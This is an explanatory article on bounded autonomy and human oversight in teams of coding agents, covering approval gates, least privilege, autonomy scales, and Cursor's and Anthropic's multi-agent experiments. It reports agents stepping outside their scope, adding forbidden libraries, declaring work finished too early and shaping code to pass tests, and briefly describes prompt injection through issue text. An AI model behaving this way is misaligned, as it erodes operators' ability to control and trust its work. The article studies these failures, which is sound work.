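# Bounded autonomy, roles and human oversight in teams of AI agents that write and run software

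## What it means to bound an agent's autonomy

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as editing files, running commands or calling online services. Many programmers now run teams of agents that write, test, merge and operate software at the same time. One person, the operator, sets the agents to work, supervises them and can stop or correct them. Under bounded autonomy, each agent acts without asking inside a stated scope, and the system refuses any action beyond that scope or passes it to someone else. This lets the operator keep some control without approving every command, which would leave little benefit in using a team.

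Software teams created many of the bounds before agents existed, to catch human programmers' mistakes. These bounds apply at points along the process of releasing a change to a program to the public.

### One change, from request to production

Suppose customers of an online shop complain that a discount code takes money off twice. An employee records the complaint as an issue, a note that describes a fault or a possible improvement. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared store of the program's files and their change history. GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, has a guide to its own workflow that describes common next steps, and an agent can now do almost all of them.

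Whoever takes the job, human or agent, first creates a branch, a parallel version of the code that they can change without affecting the main version. Each saved change on the branch is a commit, which has a unique ID and a record of who changed what and when, according to GitHub's glossary. The workflow guide advises putting one complete change in each commit, so that a person can later undo it without losing the rest. An agent can do little harm to the shop's code at this stage, and the operator can discard the branch if the work goes wrong.

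When the fix looks ready, its author opens a pull request, which proposes the change and holds it for review before it joins the main code. Automated tests run on the new version and report any failures. Reviewers read the differences between the old and new code, comment on individual lines and ask for corrections. Once they approve, someone merges the branch into the main code. An administrator can also protect the main branch, so that the platform blocks any merge until the required tests pass and the required reviewers approve. This creates an approval gate, a point that work cannot pass until a human or a predefined check approves it. A human can step in here with little disruption because the new code has not yet reached customers.

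Deployment puts the merged code into production, the live system that customers use. A company can add a second gate here. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, it can name up to six people or teams as reviewers, any one of whom can approve a deployment. Until one of them does, the deployment job cannot read the passwords and keys stored for production. A deployment can still pass every gate without a human having looked at it, because administrators can bypass this one unless the company turns that option off, and a company may let an outside monitoring service give approvals automatically.

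If the new version causes problems, the team performs a rollback, which puts the previous version back into production. A human can order this, and so can an agent that watches the live system. A rollback restores the old code but not lost data. If the faulty version deleted customers' orders, the shop needs a backup to recover them.

### Capability, instructions and permissions

A company that uses several agents in this way has to decide what each one does. A role is an agent's standing job in the team, including its duties and the work it must leave to others. For example, one agent might write fixes while another only reviews them. An agent's scope of action is the files, systems and commands it is able or permitted to use. An escalation path is how a blocked or uncertain agent passes a problem to another agent or to a human.

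The words "can or may" distinguish what an agent is able to do from what it is permitted to do. Its abilities depend largely on its model, and a strong model can generate the commands to delete a database. Whether the agent can actually delete it also depends on the agent's environment and its credentials, the keys or tokens that let their holder use a system. Instructions set what the agent is permitted to do, often in a few sentences of the text that the model is given before it starts work.

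An agent may be told not to touch a shop's order database but hold a testing key that also opens it. The ban then works only as long as the model follows it. Without the key, the agent's commands to the database fail however the model behaves.

One way to bound an agent's autonomy is to limit what it can access. In computer security, this is called least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists it as a design principle. Every user and program should have only the rights needed for the job, so that an accident or attack does less damage. Sandboxing applies a similar idea to the agent's environment by running the agent in a closed-off space where it can reach only chosen files and network addresses.

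GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which can take on an issue and return a pull request, illustrates both. It runs in a sandbox with a firewall between it and the internet, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. The agent can push commits to only one branch. It cannot approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own as ready for review. By default, automated workflows do not run on its code until a person with write access has reviewed the code and clicked a button to allow them. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count one from the person who requested the work, so another reviewer has to approve it.

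These limits matter most when the agent has gone wrong. An outsider can plant instructions to the agent in the text of an issue, an attack known as prompt injection. GitHub filters out hidden text, but a visible sentence might still mislead the model. A misled agent still could not merge anything, but it could propose bad code, which the reviewer would have to catch. The limits also work only if the agent cannot alter them, which is why some writers separate data-plane authority, the power to act within a delivery pipeline, from control-plane authority, the power to change the pipeline's rules.

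### Autonomy levels

An agent's scope of action does not determine how often it must stop and ask. An autonomy level grades how much an agent may do before a human must act. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats scope and autonomy separately, so an agent may have permission to take part in an action but still need human approval to carry it out.

Such scales come from research on remote-controlled machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They focused on supervisory control, in which a machine decides for itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. The operator of a coding agent has a similar role today.

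Their ten-level scale became the standard reference. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives a version in plain words. At the first level the system offers no help. At the next three it offers all the options, then a few, then one. At the fifth it acts if the person approves, and at the sixth it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the seventh it acts and then informs the person, at the eighth it informs them only on request, and at the ninth only if the system finds it necessary. At the tenth it acts with no human involvement. The step from approval to veto is a large one for a busy operator, because failing to respond no longer stops the system from acting.

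A single grade is too coarse for most real systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. The shop might let an agent read error logs and diagnose faults on its own but only suggest a repair. The FAA's chapter recommends the same limit where uncertainty and risk are greater, with automation going no further than suggesting a preferred option. Under that rule, an agent could draft the command that deletes old orders, but a human would run it.

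*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels of autonomy by the part left to the user. It illustrates each level with the same research request, a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The examples in the table apply the paper's definitions to the shop's code instead.

| Level and user's part | What the user does | Controls the agent must have | Example in software |
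|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and directs each step | The user starts or approves every action | A programmer writes the discount function and accepts or rejects the lines the agent suggests |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Control passes both ways; both sides see progress | The programmer repairs the function while the agent writes tests, then takes over a test the agent cannot finish |
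| 3. Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences when the agent asks | Ways to give feedback richer than yes or no | The agent plans and writes the repair, but asks how the shop wants two discounts to combine |
| 4. Approver | Resolves blockers, supplies credentials, signs off consequential actions | Requests for approval, on conditions the user can set | The agent repairs and tests the code alone, then waits for a yes before merging |
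| 5. Observer | Watches the activity logs | An emergency off switch | The agent finds the fault in the logs, repairs it and deploys the repair, and nobody has to agree |

Feng and colleagues use "operator" more narrowly than the definition given at the start, to mean the user who directs every step of a level 1 agent. In the broader sense, a person who supervises agents is their operator at any of the five levels, even when the only control left is an off switch.

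The paper's central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background. This seems right, and it means that a company can install a better model without loosening its controls.

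The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy fits the claim less well. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human involvement, then adds more and more until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The agent's grade is the level at which it reaches that rate. A weak agent built never to ask for anything would fail the first round and so miss level 5, even though it has the highest autonomy by the paper's own definition. Under-grading such an agent is a safety problem because it is prone to failure and doesn't ask anyone before it acts.

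Real products also span more than one level. Feng and colleagues put GitHub's Copilot agent, as it stood in June 2025, at level 3. According to GitHub's documentation for the cloud agent, a user can push commits straight to the agent's branch, as a collaborator would, request changes in a comment, as a consultant would, and withhold the merge, as an approver would. The level is a useful summary of a design, but it does not replace a list of what the human can do at each gate. Other schemes grade different things, as the US Department of War does with six levels for tasks. Some schemes build on the five levels, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) does when it adopts them and calls for stricter governance as the level rises.

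### What changes with a team

Most of these scales describe one person and one machine. In a team, some agents direct others. A planner divides a goal into tasks and assigns them, and a worker carries out one assigned task. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) divides autonomy into four kinds of authority: to execute a task, to split it into smaller ones, to start new tasks, and to change the collaboration itself, including who takes part and which constraints apply. A planner needs at least the authority to split tasks, while a worker needs only the authority to execute them. An agent with all four could rewrite other agents' roles. The paper offers the scheme as a conceptual proposal and illustrates it on one requirements-analysis tool, but gives no evidence that a given division of authority works better.

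Agents that work side by side can also undo each other's work. Separate branches isolate their changes only until the merge. If two branches change the same line, or one edits a file that the other deletes, the platform reports a merge conflict and someone has to resolve it. The platform doesn't detect every conflict, though. For example, one agent might rename the discount function while another, on its own branch, adds a call to the old name. Both branches pass their tests and merge cleanly, but the merged program breaks because the old name no longer exists.

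Responsibility is also harder to assign. Suppose one agent wrote a faulty change, a reviewer agent passed it and a third agent deployed it. The writer's instructions may have left checking to the reviewer, and the reviewer's may have left it to the automated tests. GitHub names Copilot as the author of its commits and the developer who requested the work as co-author, with a link to the session log. An investigator can see from this who started the job, but not who should have caught the fault. Approval also becomes ambiguous, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" of an agent to be another agent. A worker at level 4 may wait for approval as required, but its approver may be a planner that no human is watching.

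An operator may also have too much work to review. Suppose twenty agents each open three pull requests a day. Reading all sixty carefully, at ten minutes each, takes ten hours. The operator will skim them, approve them unread, or let a reviewer agent decide. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level 4, along with agents' difficulty in recognising which of their actions are consequential enough to ask about. Monitoring the logs instead does not solve the problem. The FAA stated in its 2003 guidance that people cannot stay aware of a system passively, and that less active involvement may slow their response in an emergency.

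An autonomy level alone therefore says rather little about how safe a team is. Four questions get further, and they can be put to an accident as well as to a design:

1. Who assigned the roles? A human may have fixed them in advance, a planner may hand them out as the work goes on, or the agents may have had to sort them out among themselves.
2. What enforced the limits? An instruction depends on the model's obedience, while a missing credential, a sandbox or a protected branch does not.
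3. How did trouble reach a human? An agent may have reported it along an escalation path, a gate may have halted the work, or the operator may have found out from the damage.
4. What could the human do by then? Rejecting a pull request, stopping an agent mid-task and rolling back a deployment are different powers, and none of them restores a deleted database.

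## Cursor's planners and workers, and a team without a manager

Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, has tried several ways of dividing work among agents and has published what went wrong with most of them. Its first big test was to write a web browser from scratch in the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many kinds of mistake. A browser is too much for one agent, its many parts have to work together, and public standards describe in detail what it should do.

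Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, started with a single agent that wrote a plan and then followed it, with regular reminders to keep going. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent lost track of what it was doing, often stopped and declared success, and got stuck on complicated details. But it wrote small pieces of code well, which was a reason to try a team of agents.

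### Four designs

The first team had no hierarchy. All the agents had the same job and shared one file, where each checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor put a lock on the file so that only one agent at a time could change it. But agents held the lock too long or failed to release it. Some tried to take it when they already had it, and others edited the file without it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the first account of the project, from January 2026, reports that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. The second account puts the low end at one.

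Cursor then dropped the lock. Agents could read the file freely, and the system rejected a write only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This cut the waiting, but no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole, so they all chose small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts.

The second design gave agents separate roles. A planner set out the approach and what the team had to deliver. An executor was solely responsible for completing the plan and handed tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved most of the coordination problems, because workers could concentrate on one task while another agent oversaw the whole project. But each round took as long as its slowest worker, and because all the planning came first, agents that went in an unhelpful direction continued until the next round.

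So Cursor removed the separate planner and the judge, and let the executor plan as it went along. The executor now had to explore the code, plan, hand out tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the project was finished. It went to sleep at random, refused to hand out more than a few narrow tasks, wrote code itself and declared the work complete too early. Lin attributes these failures to the executor having too many roles at once.

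Cursor kept the fourth design, which separates planning from coding. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. When it can split off part of the goal, it starts a subplanner, which takes full responsibility for that part and can start subplanners of its own. Each worker has its own copy of the repository and does its task without talking to other workers or knowing about the larger system. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview by the programmer Simon Willison, shows one such team, with nine planners and 111 tasks in progress, working on CSS, the rules that control how web pages look.

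When a worker finishes, it writes a report called a handoff, which the system sends to the planner that asked for the work. The handoff covers what the worker did and any concerns, findings and departures from the task. After reading it, a planner that thought its part was finished may plan more work. Subplanners report to their own planners in the same way. Problems can be escalated up to the root planner, which is also an agent. Google has since chosen an arrangement for its Antigravity coding tool in which agents are less isolated. In *Swarm (/swarm)*, named agents coordinate on a shared message board and a verifier checks their work.

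In a later post, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin suggests why the split works. A model can take only so much text into account at once, so an agent that does everything tends to lose track of either the overall goal or the details of the current task. Splitting the roles spares planners from reading much code and workers from thinking about the whole project. Lin suspects that this matters more than having many agents work in parallel. The explanation is plausible, but Cursor changed its models and prompts along with the roles, so its sequence of designs is weaker evidence than other researchers' controlled comparisons of team structures.

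### Two checks that stalled the work

Cursor originally had one more role, the integrator, an agent responsible for quality across the whole project. It merged the workers' changes so that hundreds of workers weren't all trying to merge at once. This made it an approval gate, and it couldn't keep up. Cursor tried changing its prompts, then removed the role and let workers merge their own changes. At 1,000 commits an hour, which the team later reached, a single integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each commit. The operator with sixty pull requests to read has the same problem of too many changes for one reviewer, though they arrive much more slowly.

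The other check applied to every commit. Cursor at first required the code to be completely correct before a worker could commit anything. A small error, such as a typo that stopped the program from compiling, could therefore halt the whole team, because no worker that picked up the change could commit until someone repaired it. This gave every worker a reason to leave its assigned scope, and many tried to fix the same error at once and interfered with each other's repairs.

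Cursor relaxed the rule so that workers could commit code with small errors and carry on while other agents fixed them. Lin reports that the number of errors stayed low and steady. The February account also suggests a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and cleans it up before release. Accepting small errors in exchange for speed seems fair in an experiment, but it makes the cleanup essential, because one remaining error in a compiled language can leave the team with no working program.

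### The browser and its critics

Under the final design, agents worked on the browser for about a week. Around 2,000 worked at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine, and each machine's team had its own part of the project. Lin puts the peak rate at about 1,000 commits an hour, but the average was much lower. The repository held nearly 30,000 commits in late January, which averages under 180 an hour even if all of them were made during that week.

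Nobody intervened during the run. "The only thing you can do is stop it," Lin told Willison. To change direction, an operator had to end the run and start another with new instructions. On Feng and colleagues' scale, this is level 5, where the human observes and has an off switch.

The instructions also had gaps, which the agents filled themselves. Cursor wanted a browser written from scratch but hadn't said which existing code libraries were off limits. Agents brought in a library that handles page layout, a large part of what the project was supposed to build. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine because other agents hadn't finished theirs, intending to remove it later. Cursor named the forbidden libraries in a later run, and Lin reports that this corrected the problem. Instructions weren't enough to deal with slow code, so Cursor also had to enforce time limits.

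Two days after the announcement, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reports that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly, and that the project had merged recent pull requests while their automatic checks were failing. At the peak rate, 100 commits is only six minutes' work, so the browser may have compiled earlier. Still, the failures show how a steady rate of small errors can leave no moment when the whole program works. Even if agents fix each error within a few commits, new ones may arrive just as fast.

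Cursor soon added build instructions. Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note named after Cursor's own post. Google's homepage looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Red Hot Cyber reported that other developers got the code to compile after fixing bugs, but it also quoted a consultant who took the project as proof that agents can produce non-functional software at scale. Cursor itself made modest claims for the result, and one of its engineers told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

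The code would be hard for anyone to take over. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a system that scores 4. The firm sells the software that calculates these scores, but the low scores fit how the agents worked. Thousands of them had added code, and after Cursor removed the integrator, no agent had the job of checking all of it.

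The most awkward comparison for Cursor is with a basic browser that its critic, embedding-shapes, built in three days by directing a single agent. That browser has 20,000 lines of Rust and uses no outside Rust libraries, while Cursor's has more than a million lines. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found the smaller browser's code readable and its pages mostly correct, with an image missing. The projects differ in ambition, so this isn't a fair comparison. But a working page renderer clearly doesn't require a swarm of agents, and the small project had a skilled person who could correct the agent along the way, which the large one lacked.

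### New rules for the swarm

By July 2026 Cursor had rebuilt the system. It replaced Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, with its own program, which handles up to about 1,000 commits a second. Every change passes through this program, so Cursor could build some of its coordination rules into it. Cursor left other rules as instructions to the agents.

Two planners that don't know about each other may build the same thing in different ways. Cursor now tries to avoid this duplicate work with a rule that exists only in the prompt. Planners must settle design questions before they delegate, and make sure that no question has to be decided in two branches of the plan.

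Planners that do know about each other may still disagree and keep reversing each other's edits. In the online shop, one planner might subtract discounts before tax and another after. Merging the files can't resolve that, because the disagreement is about what the program should do. So agents record their decisions in shared design documents, and any code that relies on a decision contains a compiler-checked reference to the document. If two decisions conflict, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references show which code has to change.

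Ordinary merge conflicts now go to a neutral agent. In January Lin had written that workers could handle these themselves. Six months later Cursor had concluded that workers are bad at it, and either overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. The neutral agent does part of the old integrator's job, much as a merge queue does in Gas Town, another system for running teams of agents. But it is used only when changes conflict, so other work doesn't have to wait for it.

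Very large files caused many of the collisions. They grew because each agent added a little and none was responsible for the total. A worker can now flag such a file, and the system then blocks new commits while another agent splits it into smaller ones. This block doesn't depend on the other workers following instructions.

Cursor also deliberately loosened the bounds. Agents tended to leave a program's core code alone even when it needed to change. Lin attributes this to their training on projects with humans in charge. An agent that thinks a core change is worthwhile may now make a small patch outside its scope, with a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and each agent that encounters the failure reads the comment and adapts its own part.

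In the browser project, workers that left their scope had been a sign of trouble. Under the new rule, an agent must at least give a reason, and the affected agents get an alert. But the agent that wants to leave its scope also decides whether doing so is justified, and its patch takes effect before anyone else agrees to it. The compiler also misses many changes in what the code does. If an agent renames the shop's discount function, every use of the old name fails and the other agents find out. But if it makes the function return cents instead of euros, the program may still compile and charge customers the wrong amount.

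Reviewer agents might catch that. Cursor found that no single kind of reviewer caught everything, so it uses several with different information. One might get the full record of a worker's session, another only the finished work, and a third only the codebase. Cursor also tried different models as reviewers. Variety helps if it makes the reviewers miss different faults. If each of three reviewers misses one fault in five and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault only once in 125 cases. If they all miss the same faults, one in five still gets through, however many reviewers there are. Lin suspects that the reviewers did a lot to keep quality up, but reports no run without them for comparison.

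A last addition, the Field Guide, is a folder of notes the agents write for each other. The system puts its index into every agent's prompt at the start. Cursor limits its length and leaves the contents to the agents. The notes save later agents from repeating earlier discoveries, but they also give agents some influence over the instructions other agents receive, so a mistaken note could mislead the whole team.

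### Rebuilding a database

Cursor compared the new system with the old one by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database engine, from its 835-page manual. It withheld the source code, the finished program, the test suites and internet access. It graded the results with a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and did not tell the agents the suite existed. Agents that can see their tests may write code that does little beyond passing them. Cursor's staff also read the code after each run to look for cheating. The models could still have relied on memory, because SQLite's source code is public and they had probably seen it in training.

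Both systems used the same models and had the same amount of time. After four hours, the new system scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. All four runs of the new system later reached 100%.

In the runs with Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in about two hours, some 70 times the new system's pace, but most of that work was wasted. It had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours and scored 80%. In the old run, 1,173 agents touched the most contested file, which had 7,771 conflicts. The most contested file in the new run had 47. The old system also split the program into 54 packages, three of which did the same job of handling SQL, the language of database queries. The new one settled on nine packages early and kept to them.

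These totals differ partly because the new system's agents made far fewer changes, though they kept a larger share of them. At a seventieth of the old pace, the system would have made about 2,000 commits in four hours, so there could still have been one conflict for every two or three commits. That is better than the old rate of roughly one per commit, but by much less than the totals suggest.

The new system's finished programs were also much shorter. With Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one wrote 9,908. With Opus 4.8 as planner, the old system reached 97% with 19,013 lines, and the new one reached 100% with 4,645.

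Cursor tried four combinations of models, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the cost of each:

| Planner | Worker | Cost to rebuild SQLite |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

In the cheapest run, the workers cost $411 and the planners cost $928, or 69% of the total. Yet the workers handled the vast majority of the tokens, the small pieces of text that companies charge for when they sell the use of a model. If the workers' share was 90%, each planner token cost about twenty times as much as a worker token. Cursor could afford the higher price because the planners used so few tokens.

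In the GPT-5.5 run the proportions were reversed, with the workers costing $9,373 and the planners about $1,200, so nearly all of the saving came from the workers. The Decoder's figures suggest that the gap reflects both lower prices and lower token use, although The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to prices. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the cheapest run used 2.6 billion. Lower prices explain roughly a fourfold difference in the workers' cost, and lower use explains the rest.

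A better planner didn't always make the workers cheaper. Fable 5 cost slightly less than Opus 4.8 as a planner because it used far fewer tokens. But its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's workers, and the whole run cost two-thirds more.

The experiment is good evidence that the new system beats the old one at this task. It is weaker evidence of why, since Cursor introduced all the fixes together and reports one run for each combination. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Composer and calls Grok 4.5 its own. The rules may not carry over to other models, either. The system relies so heavily on instructions that changing the model also changes the system's limits. Cursor wanted to include OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model took the wording of the prompts more literally and set off runaway spirals unlike anything Cursor saw with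 the others.

### Sixteen agents and no planner

Anthropic tried a team with no manager. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks in early 2026 and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

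Each agent ran in a loop, picking a task, doing it, merging the result and starting again in a fresh session with no memory of the last one. No agent gave orders or could communicate directly with the others. They left progress notes in the repository and usually chose whatever seemed the next most obvious problem.

To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim and forced the second agent to choose another task. The agent deleted its file when it finished.

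Locks of this kind worked for Carlini's 16 agents after failing for Cursor's 20, a difference in team size too small to explain the result. Cursor's single lock guarded a file that every agent needed, so an agent that forgot to release it held up all the others. Each of Carlini's locks covered one task, so a forgotten lock would have blocked only that task while the other fifteen agents carried on. Git also enforced the claims, so the agents didn't need to understand locking. The two teams used different models, which may also have helped.

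Above all, the tests gave the agents plenty of separate tasks. A compiler's test suite consists of many small programs that the compiler must translate correctly. Each failing test is a job that an agent can take on, and a passing test shows that the job is done. The tests therefore filled much of the role that planners and a judge had in Cursor's system, so Carlini spent more effort on them than on anything else. They had to be nearly perfect, because agents given a faulty test would solve the wrong problem.

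The arrangement broke down when the agents began to compile the core of Linux. This was one huge task, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Locks couldn't help because there were no separate tasks to lock. Carlini then used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A test program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux then worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If Linux failed, the program could narrow down which of those files were at fault by recompiling some of them with GCC. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files.

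Carlini also gave some agents special roles. One merged duplicate code, one made the compiler faster, and one made the compiled programs more efficient. Another criticised the design as an experienced Rust programmer might and restructured the code, and another kept the documentation up to date. Carlini himself acted as a manager of sorts by assigning these roles in advance and changing the tests when the agents got stuck.

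Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop commits from breaking working code. A similar rule had stalled Cursor's team, but Carlini's was less demanding because it protected what already worked without requiring everything to be correct. His agents also worked at a far slower pace, about six sessions an hour, so fewer of them were waiting when something broke.

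The agents ran commands without asking permission, but in sandboxes with no internet access. One accidentally killed the loop that was running it by using a command that shuts down every session of a common command-line program. On a programmer's own computer, the same command could have interrupted other work too.

A team that takes its tasks from tests will be only as good as the tests. The compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. It also relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. In the review *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created the widely used Clang compiler, compares the compiler to the work of a strong undergraduate team. Lattner found design choices aimed at passing tests and expects the compiler to do poorly on programs the tests don't cover.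 Carlini was also uneasy, because when tests pass, it is easy to assume that the job is finished, and programmers may release software that no one has personally checked.

### Without users or live data

Neither company let these agents work on a live system. The browser, database and compiler had no customers while the agents were building them, and the agents had no access to anyone's data. If a run went wrong, the operator could stop it, delete the code and lose only time and money. Cursor could therefore tolerate a steady rate of errors and let agents patch code outside their scope. In a live online shop, hundreds of customers may pay the wrong price during a ten-minute error, and another agent's later fix won't refund them. The experiments also had no attackers, so they can't show how one misled agent would affect a team whose members share notes and trust the work they hand each other.

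*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how 64 agents rewrote Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Each agent that wrote code had at least two reviewer agents, and a human watched and corrected the process. The new version passed the whole test suite before the merge, but Anthropic reports that 19 faults were later found in features that used to work, and that all have since been fixed.

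Cursor has turned its planner into a product. Lindh's *Introducing Projects* announced in September 2026 a coordinator that directs other agents and writes no code itself. The operator can talk to it at any time, which allows the steering that the browser run lacked. Cursor describes operators who check each change closely at first and review less as the fixes hold up, but it sets no standard for when to review less and leaves that to the operator. The company's own engineers who mainly use the product merge six times as many pull requests, though this doesn't measure how well their code works.

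By November several of Cursor's teams were using the product for on-call work, in which engineers take turns dealing with problems in live systems. In *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*, Khandelwal describes an engineer who took over from a colleague and whose coordinator already had information on which incidents were still open. The post describes only this one success and doesn't report how many failures there were.

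## Experiments on how agent teams fail

Cursor's account can't show which of its changes made the difference. Researchers have looked for causes with smaller tasks and more controlled conditions. Some have read the logs of failed runs, others have given the same tasks to differently organised teams, and one has planted a cheat in a team's shared records to see how many agents would copy it.

### What went wrong in older teams

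For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected more than 1,600 traces, the full logs of what the agents in a team wrote and did. The traces came from seven systems for running teams of agents, on tasks such as programming and mathematics. One of these systems, ChatDev, imitates a software company and gives its agents roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester.

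Six experts closely read about 150 traces and sorted the failures into 14 types. They refined the definitions until people who labelled the same traces independently mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). A language model then labelled the full set. In a test, its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

| Category | Share of failures | Main types, and those that concern roles |
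|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), breaking the task specification (11.8%), breaking the role specification (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
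| Checking the work | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages are shares of all the failures in the traces, not the chance that a run will fail in a particular way. In an earlier version of the work, with about 200 traces, the three categories made up 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% of failures, and later papers such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still use those figures.

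Agents rarely stepped outside their roles, though ChatDev's product officer agent sometimes made decisions that belonged to the chief executive agent. Agents broke the terms of the task about eight times as often. They withheld information even less often than they stepped outside their roles, although the labelling may have missed some cases because an omitted fact is harder to spot in a log than a repeated step. In one example, an agent that handled a phone app didn't tell its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor didn't ask, and kept failing to log in.

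Poor checking was common even in teams that had a reviewer. ChatDev's reviewers might confirm that a chess program compiled without checking that it followed the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev. Clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an extra check of the program against the original goal raised it by 15.6. It therefore seems worth specifying in a reviewer's role what it must compare the work with, instead of only telling it to review. The gains come from one system and one small set of programming tasks, so their size may differ in other teams.

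The failure rates are out of date because the teams ran on models such as GPT-4o, which are far weaker than today's, but some of the failures persist. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) let agents consult a stronger model and sorted the remaining failures into the same 14 types. Poor checking was still common on SWE-bench, a set of real repairs to public software projects. When an outside rule decided when an agent should consult the adviser, the agent often ignored the advice, so an escalation path can deliver help that the agent doesn't use.

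Many of the original failures may have had little to do with teamwork, since a single agent can also repeat a step or misread a task. In *EAIR* (2026), a newer model searched 100 of the traces for risks that arise between agents and reported none in 71 of them. This doesn't contradict the earlier labels, which covered failures of any kind. But a list of failures can't show how much the team structure contributed to them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that designers can't predict from a team's structure which of the 14 types of failure it is likely to have. Learning how structure affects failure requires running different structures on the same tasks.

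### When a single agent does better

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested single agents and four kinds of team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure. They kept the tools and instructions the same throughout.

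| Structure | How the agents work together | Average success | Average turns per task | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with each other until they agree | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
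| Centralised | A coordinator hands out tasks, checks the results and combines them | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, with some direct messages between workers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied greatly by task. On financial analysis, a coordinator and its workers succeeded 63.1% of the time, against 34.9% for a single agent. On a planning benchmark based on the building game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best kind of team 34.6% and the worst 17%.

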